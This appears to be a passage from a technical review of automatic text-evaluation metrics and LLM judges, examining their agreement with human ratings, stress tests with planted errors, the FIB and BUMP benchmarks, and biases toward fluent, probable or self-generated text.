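The researchers labeled an answer a hallucination if its metric score fell below a cutoff. For the first column of the table, they chose the cutoff that agreed best with the human labels on the same answers being scored, so that column shows each metric's best case. For the second, they chose the cutoff using two thirds of the answers and applied it to the remaining third. The figures are averages over the three models that wrote the answers.

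| Metric | Kappa, best-case cutoff | Kappa, cutoff chosen on other answers |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore, reference → answer | 0.335 | 0.287 |
| BARTScore, answer → reference | 0.411 | 0.381 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.433 | 0.404 |
| BERTScore | 0.429 | 0.399 |
| Entailment model | 0.330 | not reported |

BARTScore did no better here than BERTScore or even ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share. All three matched human ratings far less closely than two people's ratings matched each other.

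BARTScore's errors depended on the direction of the score. When it measured the probability of the answer given the reference, it flagged 155 correct answers and missed 139 hallucinations. Measuring the probability of the reference given the answer instead reduced the false alarms to 90 but increased the missed hallucinations to 164. False alarms probably fell because a true extra detail makes an answer less probable given a short reference, but lowers the probability of the reference given the answer much less.

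BARTScore's best cutoff also varied with the model that wrote the answers. In the reference-to-answer direction, it was −3.18 for Llama 3, −3.08 for Mistral and −4.46 for Gemma 2. Applying Llama 3's cutoff to Gemma 2's answers would flag many that Gemma 2's own cutoff would accept.

Agreement with human ratings depends heavily on what an evaluator is designed to measure. The entailment model judges whether the reference supports the whole answer. At its usual cutoff of 0.5, it flagged 468 of the 499 correct answers, largely because they included information that the reference did not. Reaching its kappa of 0.330 required lowering the cutoff to 0.01.

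Prompted judges could have the same problem when asked to flag anything the reference did not support. GPT-5.4's average kappa was only 0.19 with that prompt, but rose to 0.72 when the prompt asked for contradictions and false details instead. Claude Opus 4.7 did well with both prompts, at 0.72 and 0.74. With a suitable prompt, these recent judges agreed with people much better than BARTScore did. But their training may have covered some of the facts, while BARTScore used an older, smaller model and had only a short reference to check against. The study does not show how the judges would compare with a likelihood metric built on a model of their own size.

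### Agreement that comes from fluency

In SummEval, the more fluent systems also tend to be more faithful, so a metric could agree with the faithfulness ratings by measuring only fluency. The same problem arises in translation.

In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) measured how closely fidelity and fluency go together in machine translation. They used data from WMT's 2023 and 2024 competitions, in which professional annotators had marked each error with its type and severity. They scored each system separately for errors of meaning and errors of fluency, then compared the systems in pairs. Across the five datasets, the system with better fidelity was also more fluent in 67% to 74% of pairs.

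A metric that measured fluency perfectly and ignored the source would therefore put 67% to 74% of the pairs in the right order for fidelity, which corresponds to a Kendall correlation between 0.33 and 0.49. These figures are for whole systems, so they are not directly comparable with the segment-level correlations of about 0.34 for WMT19. But they show that a metric can correlate moderately with fidelity without checking meaning.

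The choice of systems can greatly change how well a fluency ranking matches the overall ranking. Shayegh and colleagues compared rankings by fluency and by fidelity with the ranking by all errors combined, which WMT uses to judge metrics. The fluency ranking agreed with this overall ranking on 76% of pairs, and the fidelity ranking on 96%. The researchers then built artificial systems that differed mainly in one quality. When the systems differed mainly in fidelity, the fluency ranking agreed with the overall ranking on only 53% of pairs, little better than chance. When they differed mainly in fluency, the fluency ranking agreed on 82% and the fidelity ranking on only 62%.

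These percentages are what a perfect fluency metric would score in each test, so the same metric would look nearly useless in one and impressive in the other. In the real WMT data, systems varied about three times as much in fidelity as in fluency, so Shayegh and colleagues conclude that the competition favours metrics that measure fidelity. The difference arises partly because annotators penalise errors of meaning more heavily, and partly because of which systems took part. The older summarisation datasets may have a different balance. Yuan and colleagues suggest that BARTScore's correlations on Newsroom may exceed 0.6 because the dataset has only seven systems, whose quality is easy to tell apart.

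AlignScore is meant to judge only fidelity, but in Lai and colleagues' test on SummEval, it correlated almost as strongly with ratings of fluency (0.291) as with ratings of fidelity (0.328). Either AlignScore also responds to fluency, or the two ratings are closely related in this dataset. Either way, a high correlation with the fidelity ratings is not enough to show that a metric checks facts.

A partial correlation can give a rough idea of how much of a metric's agreement remains after allowing for fluency. With m for the metric, c for ratings of fidelity and f for ratings of fluency, it is

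r(m, c given f) = [r(m, c) − r(m, f) × r(f, c)] / √[(1 − r(m, f)²)(1 − r(f, c)²)]

In Lai and colleagues' test, BARTScore's correlation was 0.384 with fidelity ratings and 0.342 with fluency ratings. If the two kinds of rating had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, a figure invented for this example, BARTScore's partial correlation with fidelity, controlling for fluency, would be about 0.26, roughly a third lower. BERTScore's would fall from 0.190 to about 0.10. BARTScore's correlation with fidelity would still be higher than BERTScore's, and fluency alone would not account for it.

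Even this correction would be incomplete. It removes the effect of fluency as raters judged it, but noise in their ratings would leave some of that effect in place. It also doesn't account for familiar content and copied wording, which raise likelihood scores and may, like fluency, correlate with fidelity.

A more direct control is an evaluator given neither the source nor the reference. WMT's 2025 baselines included Sentinel-cand, which rates a translation from its text alone. Any agreement with human ratings must therefore come from the translation's wording, content or other clues in the text. Shayegh and colleagues built a similar evaluator and trained it only on fluency errors. They also measured fluency using Gemma 3 4B's perplexity without the source. For a likelihood metric, the closest equivalent is the same model's score for the text alone. If that score agreed with fidelity ratings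 nearly as well as the model's score given the source, the source would contribute little to the metric's success.

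## Tests in which errors are planted in the text

Human ratings mix the effects of fluency, copied wording and fidelity, so agreement with them does not show which of these a metric responds to. A more direct test is to damage a good text in a known way and see whether its score falls. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports such tests on twelve metrics. The researchers took text written by people, applied one kind of damage to all of it, and compared the average scores before and after. A metric failed if the damaged texts scored at least as high as the originals. Where they could vary the amount of damage, the score also had to keep falling as the damage grew.

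The tests used Wikipedia paragraphs, summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and translations into English. The likelihood metrics ran mostly on GPT-2 and BART, both from 2019, so the exact numbers are out of date. But several of the failures result from how the scores are calculated, so a newer model would not remove them.

### Strings of common phrases

The most striking failure involved meaningless text. He et al. collected the most frequent four-word phrases in a set of Wikipedia articles and joined them at random into strings of 256 tokens. Part of one string reads "in the middle of the site of the the course of the". They scored the strings by negative perplexity, so higher is better. GPT-2 predicted each token from the text before it, and RoBERTa predicted each token from the words on both sides.

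| Text | GPT-2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Real paragraphs | −25.6 | −3.0 |
| Random phrases from the 10 most common | −4.5 | −1.1 |
| Random phrases from the 50 most common | −11.6 | −2.5 |
| Random phrases from the 100 most common | −18.2 | −4.0 |

GPT-2 scored all three kinds of nonsense above the real paragraphs. Its probabilities were low at the start of each phrase, where the text jumps to something unrelated, and high towards the end. After "in the middle", for example, "of" is almost certain. If the four words of a phrase have probabilities of 0.02, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 (invented numbers), the perplexity is only about 4.4, because the three likelier words offset the unlikely first word.

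Repetition explains part of the result. A string of 256 tokens holds about 64 phrases, so a string built from only ten phrases uses each about six times. But a string built from 100 phrases repeats few of them, and GPT-2 still scored it above real text. The effect was weaker with three-word phrases, which contain fewer easily predicted tokens. Strings built from the 100 most common three-word phrases scored −27.4, slightly below the real paragraphs.

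These scores were computed from the text alone. When He and colleagues ran similar tests on summaries and translations, where the metrics also used a source or a reference, none of the metrics gave the random phrases misleadingly high scores, probably because the phrases had too little to do with the source or reference to be probable given either one. The phrase test therefore shows what the text-alone part of a conditional score can reward, but it does not show that BARTScore or GPTScore would score nonsense highly.

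### Repetition, missing endings and copied articles

Other kinds of damage did fool metrics that had a source. In the repetition test, He and colleagues copied the last four tokens of each text and appended them 10, 20 or 30 times. The table shows GPT-2's score for Wikipedia paragraphs and BARTScore's for news summaries, using the version of BART with further training on news. (The undamaged paragraphs score −21.8 here and −25.6 in the phrase test. The paper does not explain the difference.)

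| Copies added | GPT-2, text alone | BARTScore, source → candidate | BARTScore, reference → candidate | BARTScore, candidate → reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −21.8 | −1.376 | −2.718 | −3.249 |
| 10 | −15.5 | −1.486 | −2.122 | −3.246 |
| 20 | −10.7 | −1.224 | −1.675 | −3.251 |
| 30 | −8.1 | −1.091 | −1.451 | −3.252 |

Each copy makes the next one easier to predict, so adding copies raises the average of the token log-likelihoods but not their sum. With the article in its input, BARTScore penalised ten copies slightly but rewarded thirty. The candidate-to-reference direction, which scores only the reference's words, barely penalised thirty copies. For translations, the score from BLEURT, a trained evaluator, fell from 0.716 to 0.666 with ten copies but recovered to 0.689 with thirty.

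Cutting off the end of a text removes information and usually leaves a broken sentence. Many metrics failed this test on the summaries or on paragraph-long translations, including BARTScore given the article or the reference, BERTScore's precision and F-measure, ROUGE, UniEval's overall score, and the reference-free versions of COMET and PRISM. Likelihood metrics fail because a left-to-right model gives the remaining words the same probabilities whether or not more text follows, so the cut only removes terms from the average.

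BERTScore failed for a different reason. As the summaries got shorter, recall fell but precision rose, and the changes cancelled out in the F-measure. He and colleagues suggest that summaries of the same article resemble each other more at the beginning than at the end, so cutting the end removes the words least likely to have a match. Every metric passed on single-sentence translations, which differed from the references by only a few words.

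BARTScore's candidate-to-reference direction also passed the truncation test on summaries. But it failed several fluency tests, such as the removal of prepositions, and one version failed when the researchers reordered sentences.

The simplest trick was to submit the whole article as its own summary. The table gives average scores for the human summaries and for the copied articles.

| Metric | Human summary | Copied article |
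|---|---|---|
| BARTScore, source → candidate, average | −1.376 | −0.368 |
| BARTScore, source → candidate, sum | −83.0 | −166.3 |
| BERTScore, recall | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| BERTScore, F-measure | 0.223 | 0.065 |
| COMET, with reference | −0.575 | −0.584 |
| UniEval, overall | 0.864 | 0.920 |

A copied article is perfectly faithful to its source, so a high faithfulness score would not be wrong. He and colleagues make this point about UniEval, since none of its four questions is about brevity. The score misleads when a user reads it as a measure of overall quality. Summing token log-probabilities instead of averaging them makes BARTScore reject the copy, but also makes it favour very short summaries. In translation, the reference-free version of COMET scored untranslated German sentences slightly higher (0.126) than human translations into English (0.114), because it does not check which language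 the candidate is in. The version that uses a reference gave the human translations 0.531 and the untranslated sentences −0.079.

### What the metrics passed

Truncation was one of 18 general tests of fluency and consistency, and the metrics passed most of them. No metric failed when He and colleagues negated sentences or swapped names, nouns or verbs within a text. These changes make a text false, so likelihood metrics react to at least some errors of fidelity.

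Trained evaluators also failed some tests. In one, RoBERTa replaced words one at a time with others that fitted the sentence, without access to the source. "A security service monitors the curfew" became "The security force enforced the laws", and the score from reference-free COMET rose by 3%. It was the only metric to fail this test. UniEval, which uses the probability of the answer "Yes", gave an overall score of 0.905 to a candidate that contained no news and only asserted that it was a coherent, consistent and relevant summary. The human summaries scored 0.864. ROUGE-L did penalize the candidate, with a drop from 0.286 to 0.126.

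In the slides for their talk, He, Zhang and colleagues report at least one blind spot for every metric they tested that uses a pretrained model. One blind spot affects likelihood metrics in particular: they tend to favour text from their own underlying model. BLEU, which only counts matching words, passed every translation test, although newer metrics agree better with human ratings, so passing is not enough to make a metric good. The tests are also easy to pass, because only the average score over a whole set of texts has to fall. A metric could pass the negation test and still score many individual sentences higher after the change.

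### True and false summaries of the same article

In their benchmark, FIB, Tam and colleagues compared a true summary of a news article with a false one. The true summary is the reference summary, which they corrected where the article did not support it. The false summaries came from 22 summarisation systems, so their errors arose naturally, and annotators had judged each one inconsistent with its article. The benchmark has 3,124 pairs for 500 XSum articles and 457 pairs for 96 CNN/Daily Mail articles.

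The researchers then had 23 language models from 2022 or earlier, with 1 to 176 billion parameters, score both summaries in each pair. A model that guessed would give the true summary the higher score half the time. Their default score is the average PMI per token:

average PMI = (1/T) Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, d) − (1/T) Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T

Here d is the article and s is the summary, with tokens s₁ to s_T. (The paper prints the logarithm outside each sum, apparently by mistake.)

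On XSum, the largest model, BLOOM, gave the true summary the higher score in 72.4% of pairs. The other models ranged from 46.6% to 75.4%. Tam and colleagues suggest that T0 and FLAN-T5 did worst because they were trained on XSum's reference summaries, which often contain unsupported details. Size helped only a little. Accuracy rose from 69.7% for the smallest OPT model (1.3 billion parameters) to 75.1% for the largest (175 billion).

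Some of the errors BLOOM missed were blatant. One article reported that a prize for African leaders had gone without a winner for the fourth time in five years. BLOOM gave its higher score to a summary that said the winner had been announced.

On CNN/Daily Mail, by contrast, BLOOM scored the true summary above the false one only 9.6% of the time (9.2% in the paper's detailed results). The false summaries here are sentences copied verbatim from the article, which can mislead out of context. In one, a sentence attributed to California's utilities commission comes just before a quotation that begins "since the 2010 explosion of our natural gas transmission pipeline", so the commission seems to be speaking. The speaker was the head of the gas company.

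Tam and colleagues also paired the reference summaries with accurate summaries by the same kinds of system. This control shows how much a model's choice depends on accuracy rather than style. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which BLOOM scored the corrected reference higher under each of four scoring rules.

| Scoring rule | XSum, other summary false | XSum, other summary true | CNN/Daily Mail, other summary false | CNN/Daily Mail, other summary true |
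|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional score, sum | 48.6 | 24.5 | 16.6 | 16.7 |
| Conditional score, average | 32.1 | 24.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| PMI, sum | 59.3 | 48.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| PMI, average | 72.4 | 46.2 | 9.2 | 10.8 |

The 72.4% figure depends on PMI, which GPTScore and BARTScore do not use. With the average conditional score, BLOOM gave the false summary the higher score in about two thirds of the XSum pairs. None of the 23 models reached 50% with either form of the conditional score.

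The control columns help to explain why. The average conditional score favoured machine-written summaries whether they were true or false, and falsehood changed its figure by only about 8 points. These summaries had an advantage because the XSum systems had written them by picking the most probable token at every step. Average PMI did not strongly favour either style when both summaries were true, and falsehood changed its figure by 26 points.

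Whether a copied sentence was true made almost no difference under any of the four rules. PMI does not help, because having the article in the input raises the probability of a copied sentence more than that of almost any other text. The sum of the conditional score did best, at only 16.6%. Tam and colleagues suggest it is less biased towards copied text than PMI.

### One error at a time

Two summaries of an article usually differ in many ways besides truth. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) removed most of these differences by using minimal pairs. Paid crowd workers introduced a single error into a reference summary from CNN/Daily Mail, changing as little text as possible. In a summary about football clubs that needed more "homegrown players", for example, a worker changed "homegrown" to "foreign". The benchmark has 889 pairs. The instructions specified the type of error for 693 of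 them, and workers could choose freely for the other 196.

Ma and colleagues tested twelve metrics on these pairs, measuring consistency and the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Consistency is the percentage of pairs in which the false version gets the lower score. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true summary scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, usually from a different article. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%. All the metrics compared the summary with the article, including those that normally need a reference. The table shows eight of the metrics.

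| Metric | How it works | Consistency, set error types | Consistency, free choice | AUC, set error types | AUC, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | Likelihood | 91.9 | 93.4 | 60.1 | 57.4 |
| CoCo | Likelihood with and without key parts of the article | 90.8 | 84.7 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| QAFactEval | Questions about the summary, answered from the article | 84.0 | 85.7 | 71.5 | 71.2 |
| BERTScore | Embeddings | 81.4 | 82.1 | 55.0 | 54.1 |
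| BLEURT | Trained on human ratings | 74.5 | 77.6 | 55.1 | 52.6 |
| SummaC | Entailment, sentence by sentence | 68.4 | 73.0 | 55.9 | 56.9 |
| ROUGE-2 | Shared word pairs | 67.2 | 68.9 | 53.2 | 54.0 |
| FactCC | Trained on planted errors | 59.5 | 48.0 | 57.2 | 51.5 |

BARTScore was the most consistent metric in both parts, although it was not designed specifically to check facts. But it was only slightly better than guessing at telling true summaries from false ones across articles.

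Both results can hold because the wording is nearly constant within a pair but varies between articles. Suppose one article's true summary scores −1.0 and its false version −1.1, while another article's summaries are full of unusual names and score −1.6 for the true version and −1.7 for the false one. The metric ranks both pairs correctly, but the first article's false summary scores well above the second article's true one, so no single cutoff separates true summaries from false ones.

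A rough calculation shows how small the effect of an error is. Assume that the scores of true summaries follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that an error always lowers the score by the same amount δ. Consistency is then 100% however small δ is, while

AUC = Φ(δ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An AUC of 60.1% corresponds to a δ of about 0.36σ. In this simple model, an error costs a summary about a third of the typical variation between articles. For QAFactEval, whose AUC is 71.5%, the figure is about 0.8σ.

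Ma and colleagues recommend calibrating the more consistent metrics so that the scores of true and false summaries lie further apart. The correction would have to vary by summary and remove whatever makes some true summaries improbable, because stretching the whole scale would leave the order of the scores, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

High consistency does not mean that BARTScore can reliably choose the better of two independently written summaries of an article either. Such summaries differ in wording too, as they do in FIB, where the average conditional score did worse than guessing. The two benchmarks use different models and articles, but the gap between 32% and 92% is too large for those differences to be the most natural explanation.

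### Results by type of error

Ma and colleagues sorted the errors by what they misrepresent. A predicate error misstates the action or state, an entity error the person or thing, and a circumstance error the time, duration or place. Each is intrinsic if the false detail comes from elsewhere in the article, and extrinsic if it does not appear there. A coreference error is a pronoun or similar expression that refers to the wrong thing or to nothing. The table covers the pairs with set error types.

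| Type of error | BARTScore, consistency | BERTScore, consistency | QAFactEval, consistency | BARTScore, AUC | QAFactEval, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate, intrinsic | 96.6 | 81.0 | 79.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 |
| Predicate, extrinsic | 94.7 | 88.2 | 86.8 | 58.1 | 73.5 |
| Entity, intrinsic | 93.0 | 80.5 | 91.4 | 63.9 | 77.7 |
| Entity, extrinsic | 97.4 | 88.7 | 90.4 | 63.5 | 78.4 |
| Circumstance, intrinsic | 85.4 | 67.1 | 81.7 | 55.4 | 71.3 |
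| Circumstance, extrinsic | 85.9 | 79.5 | 85.9 | 57.0 | 73.9 |
| Coreference | 86.7 | 82.7 | 70.4 | 59.7 | 58.2 |

Wrong times and places were the hardest errors for BARTScore to detect, perhaps because one date or place often fits a sentence as well as another. Most metrics found intrinsic errors harder to detect than extrinsic ones. ROUGE-2's consistency was 57.1% for intrinsic errors and 77.7% for extrinsic ones, since a word from elsewhere in the article may still form a matching word pair. BARTScore's figures were almost equal, at 92.3% and 93.3%. With only 76 to 128 test pairs for each error type, differences of a few percentage points mean little.

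The overall figures obscure a weakness in detecting fluent falsehoods. When workers could choose their own errors, some wrote false details that suited the story. In a summary about a couple devoted to the 1960s, a worker changed the wife's "record player" to a "black and white TV". In another, about a burglary, a worker changed a "communal" elevator shaft to a "private" one. BARTScore was among the eight metrics that failed to score the false version lower in each of these pairs. Two examples are little evidence of how often this happens, but the theory predicts that a likelihood metric will miss this kind of error.

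### More recent tests

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, September 2026) describes a test based on 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with answers drawn mostly from Wikipedia. A language model produced five versions of each answer, the first an accurate paraphrase and the other four with more and more errors. In an answer about American independence, the date of the Declaration's adoption changed to "August 5, 1776", then to 1781, and the last version said the colonies had freed themselves from Spanish rule.

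The researchers measured the correlation between each method's scores and the level of damage. A perfect method would have a correlation of −1, because scores should fall as errors accumulate.

| Method | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Six prompted judges, 4 to 70 billion parameters | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS, with GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Open model plus entailment model (two versions) | −0.82 and −0.83 | −0.96 and −0.94 |

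The judges rated each answer against the reference answer in a single step. The more accurate methods split the answer into claims and checked each one, and a small model could do this about as well as a large one. A Kendall correlation of −0.86 means a judge ordered about 93% of pairs correctly, if there were no ties. The experiments have not changed since they first appeared in a 2025 workshop paper, so the judges are weaker than current ones.

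The same paper describes an earlier benchmark, FBI (2024), in which prompted judges missed more than half of the planted drops in quality on average. Small drops are harder to notice than the four-step decline in the newer test, and FBI also tests abilities other than factual accuracy.

Gharsallah and colleagues did not test a likelihood metric. If they had, a good result would have been hard to interpret, because some of the planted errors also made the English awkward. The last version of the answer about independence mentions "a proposal of the drafting of Independence" and a country called the "United States of the Colonies". A metric that measured only awkwardness might also have tracked the levels of damage.

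*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) included BARTScore. The researchers had five language models write comments explaining code in English, Dutch, Greek, Polish and Chinese. Native speakers labelled all 12,500 comments as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The researchers also made fake comments out of random tokens, some drawn from the model's whole vocabulary and some from the surrounding code, and compared every comment with the programmer's original.

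The scores of random tokens overlapped considerably with those of real comments under both BARTScore and BERTScore, though less under BARTScore. Metrics that count shared words did much better, giving most of the random tokens scores close to 0. In the earlier stress tests by He and colleagues, random phrases did not fool the metrics that had a source or reference. Both results can be true because He and colleagues compared averages over whole sets, and two sets of scores can overlap a great deal even if their averages differ.

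Katzy and colleagues then replaced BART with more than 30 other models, including some trained on code or on a single language, with up to 3.7 billion parameters. They set cutoffs on each metric's scores to sort the comments into the three categories. In every language, the BERTScore versions agreed with the native speakers better on average than the BARTScore versions did, but their classifications were much more reliable in English than in the other languages. Of the comments that BERTScore sorted as correct, 1.4% of the English ones were incorrect, compared with 23.3% of the Greek ones.

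Giving BARTScore the whole code file as context made its agreement with the native speakers much worse, in some cases no better than guessing. So a longer input does not guarantee that a likelihood metric will use the facts in it. The models in this test are small by current standards, and most of the evidence on these metrics comes from news articles, which are unlike computer code. Prompted judges came closest to the native speakers' labels but missed important errors of language and meaning.

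### How planted errors differ from real ones

FIB shows how much the source of an error can matter. Besides false summaries written by summarisation systems, Tam and colleagues tested three other kinds. For the first, a program called FactCC made simple edits to the true summary, such as swapping a name or number or negating a verb. For the second, a method called MFMA hid many of the names and other specific terms and had a model fill in the gaps. For the third, the researchers used faulty XSum references and compared them with their own corrected versions. The table shows how often BLOOM scored the true XSum summary higher than the false one.

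| Origin of the false summary | Conditional score, average | PMI, average |
|---|---|---|
| Simple edits by a program | 97.8 | 75.1 |
| Gaps filled by a model | 73.1 | 88.1 |
| Written by a summarisation system | 32.1 | 72.4 |
| Original reference with unsupported details | 26.5 | 84.9 |

The conditional score is almost perfect on simple edits and clearly better than PMI, but on summaries from real systems it is worse than guessing and far behind PMI. Testing only simple edits would therefore mislead a researcher. Tam and colleagues suggest that the program's edits often make the English less natural, which lowers the probability of the false version whether or not the model detects the contradiction. By contrast, an unsupported detail in a journalist's summary reads naturally. Correcting it often meant deleting it, which may also have lowered the corrected version's average by removing easily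 predicted tokens. Replacing the average with a sum, which favours shorter text, raises the figure in the last row from 26.5% to 70.6%.

BARTScore's high consistency on BUMP may have a similar cause. Ma and colleagues found that their edited summaries were generally less probable than a BART model's summaries of the same articles. An edit that replaces an expected word with an unexpected one lowers the score even if the model does not use the article. A text-alone score would show how much of the 92% arises this way, but the twelve metrics did not include one.

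Another control would be to change the wording but keep the facts. If swapping "doctor" for "physician" lowers a score as much as swapping "doctor" for "lawyer", the metric is responding to the choice of word and not to the error. Gharsallah and colleagues name such edits as the next step for their test. They also cite evidence that trained evaluators such as AlignScore and MiniCheck need this check, because adding empty phrases like "the document discusses" can raise the scores they give.

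Because of these confounds, a failure on a test with planted errors is more informative than a pass. Thirty copies of the same four tokens never improve a summary, so a metric that rewards them has a flaw, and anyone who wants a high score can exploit that flaw. A metric may pass only because the edits were clumsy. These tests also cannot show how often a metric will go wrong in use, because the researchers decide which errors to plant and how many. In BUMP, half of the summaries are deliberately false and each edit adds exactly one error, whereas a real system may make several errors in one summary and none in the next.

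## Whether evaluators over-rate probable text and text from their own model

In most of the planted-error tests, people wrote the original text. In everyday use, language models write the candidate texts, and the same model or a closely related one may score them. Because models write by choosing probable tokens, a likelihood metric based on the model that wrote a text will tend to score the text highly, whether or not it is good.

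### Likelihood metrics and text from their own model

He et al. tested this directly. They fine-tuned the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and had each one continue Wikipedia passages. The original versions of GPT-2 then scored the results by negative perplexity (higher is better), as did OPT-2.7B, a larger model that had written none of the text.

| Text written by | Scored by GPT-2 small | Scored by GPT-2 medium | Scored by GPT-2 large | Scored by OPT-2.7B |
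|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −21.08 | −23.20 | −22.87 | −24.24 |
| GPT-2 medium | −24.35 | −17.48 | −18.56 | −19.08 |
| GPT-2 large | −24.36 | −19.06 | −15.04 | −17.20 |

GPT-2 small, medium and large each ranked text from their own version first, so at least two of them must be wrong if one system really is the best. GPT-2 large's ranking may be right, because OPT also ranked that version's text first and larger versions usually write better.

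He and colleagues trained two sizes of BART and two of T5 to summarise news. They used each model both to write summaries and to score them as BARTScore does, by their likelihood given the article.

| Summaries written by | Scored by BART-base | Scored by BART-large | Scored by T5-small | Scored by T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | −0.270 | −0.357 | −0.359 | −0.335 |
| BART-large | −0.361 | −0.278 | −0.397 | −0.344 |
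| T5-small | −0.367 | −0.390 | −0.227 | −0.331 |
| T5-base | −0.392 | −0.389 | −0.362 | −0.226 |

Every model scored its own summaries highest, by 0.08 to 0.13. He and colleagues report that the bias extends to models of other sizes in the same family, but their figures support this only weakly. BART-large scored BART-base about 0.03 above both T5 models. When BART-base and T5-base were the evaluators, their own families led by less than 0.01, and T5-small scored BART-base slightly above T5-base. The bias was weaker when BARTScore compared the summaries with a reference instead of the article.

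In *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023) ran a larger version of this test with 20 likelihood metrics based on BART, T5, GPT-2, GPT-3, FLAN-T5 and a Cohere model. Scores tended to be highest when the same model wrote and scored the summary, especially when size and further training also matched. The effect was again stronger without a reference. Shared training data mattered too. T5 scorers trained on XSum gave higher scores to summaries from BART models trained on XSum than to those from T5 models without that training. Some metrics also gave higher scores to longer summaries, which accounts for part of the high scores.

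Liu, Moosavi and Lin compared the metrics by rescaling each one's scores so that its lowest-rated system got 0 and its highest-rated got 1. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* that this can hide a bias. If a metric over-rates its own model's poor summaries but still ranks them last, their rescaled score is 0.

### Evaluation without a reference

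Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that the problem affects every metric that works without a reference. Such a metric, M, takes a source x and a candidate y and returns a number. A text-generating model does the same when it ranks its possible outputs. So for every source, the metric has a favourite text:

g(x) = the text y for which M(x, y) is highest

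No system can beat g under this metric, and a system that writes better than g loses points for the difference.

Reference-free PRISM scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model, which makes g easy to approximate. Deutsch and colleagues did this by running that model as a translator. One German source sentence says that a man is not ill but has a mighty "Kater", which can mean a tomcat or a hangover. The model's translation says that "he has only one powerful cat" and scores −0.4, while the human translation, which mentions a hangover, scores −1.6.

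This happened often. In the 2019 WMT competition data, only one German-to-English system scored below the human translations. The translations selected using PRISM got the highest PRISM scores for every language pair, but BLEURT rated them as average. Deutsch and colleagues used metrics such as BLEURT because new human ratings would have cost too much.

They also used the outputs that PRISM scored highest in place of references, and measured how similar each system's output was to them with BERTScore. These similarity scores had an average correlation of 0.95 with the systems' PRISM scores. Scoring with PRISM was therefore nearly the same as measuring similarity to the output of PRISM's own model.

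The same test gave 0.92 for the reference-free version of COMET, a trained evaluator. But COMET was less likely to rank machine output above human translations. Deutsch and colleagues suggest that this is because its training data included human ratings of human translations.

An earlier study by Agrawal and colleagues found no sign that PRISM overrated systems for resembling its own model. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists, but that the earlier study did not find that it harmed the rankings. The two findings are compatible if the systems most like PRISM's model are also the best ones. The bias would harm the rankings once systems became better than the scoring model. Deutsch and colleagues therefore recommend using these metrics to diagnose a system's behaviour rather than to measure progress. They accept that a reference has no obvious benefit for judging some qualities,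 including a summary's fidelity to its article.

### Measuring likelihood bias in prompted judges

A prompted judge may favour text to which it assigns high probability, even though its score does not include that probability. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood bias as the tendency to rate probable text higher than people do, and improbable text lower. The paper measures this bias in three steps.

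First, they compute a likelihood score for each output, which is its log-likelihood given the input and the task description:

LS = log P(output | input, task description)

Second, they have the judge rate the output. The prompt includes eight rated examples chosen at random, and the rating is a weighted average, as in G-Eval. After rescaling the judge's ratings and the human ratings to the same mean and range, they subtract:

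US = judge's rating − human rating

They call this the unfairness score. Third, they compute the Spearman correlation between the two scores over the whole dataset:

BiasScore = ρ(LS, US)

A BiasScore of 0 means that the judge's disagreements with people have no consistent relationship with likelihood. A positive value means that the judge rates probable outputs higher than people do.

Ohi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B on data-to-text, where a system turns structured facts into sentences, and grammatical error correction, where it fixes faulty sentences. The table also shows the results of a repair described below.

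| Criterion | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, repaired | Llama 2 | Llama 2, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Data coverage | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Text structure | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Fluency | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Data-to-text overall | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Error correction overall | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

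Relevance and data coverage, which depend on the input, had the highest values in data-to-text. The reason is easier to see with covariances:

cov(LS, judge − human) = cov(LS, judge) − cov(LS, human)

People also tend to give natural wording high marks for fluency, so the second term is large and cancels much of the first. Whether a sentence covers all the facts has less to do with how natural it sounds, so if likelihood influences the judge's rating for coverage, most of that influence remains as bias. The pattern has exceptions. GPT-3.5 had the same value for correctness, which depends on the input, as for text structure, which does not. The highest value for any criterion was 0.46, for grammar in the error-correction task.

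To reduce the bias, Ohi and colleagues replaced the eight random examples in the prompt with the eight most biased cases from the training data, each with its human rating. To find these cases, they rescaled LS and US to an average of 0 and a range from −1 to 1, then chose the cases with the largest |LS + US|. This value is high for probable outputs that the judge over-rated and improbable outputs that it under-rated.

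The repair nearly eliminated Llama 2's overall bias in data-to-text but only reduced GPT-3.5's from 0.38 to 0.32. GPT-3.5's bias on fluency rose slightly, while its overall correlation with human ratings improved from 0.48 to 0.58. The examples take up space in the prompt, so the method suits short texts better than summaries of long articles.

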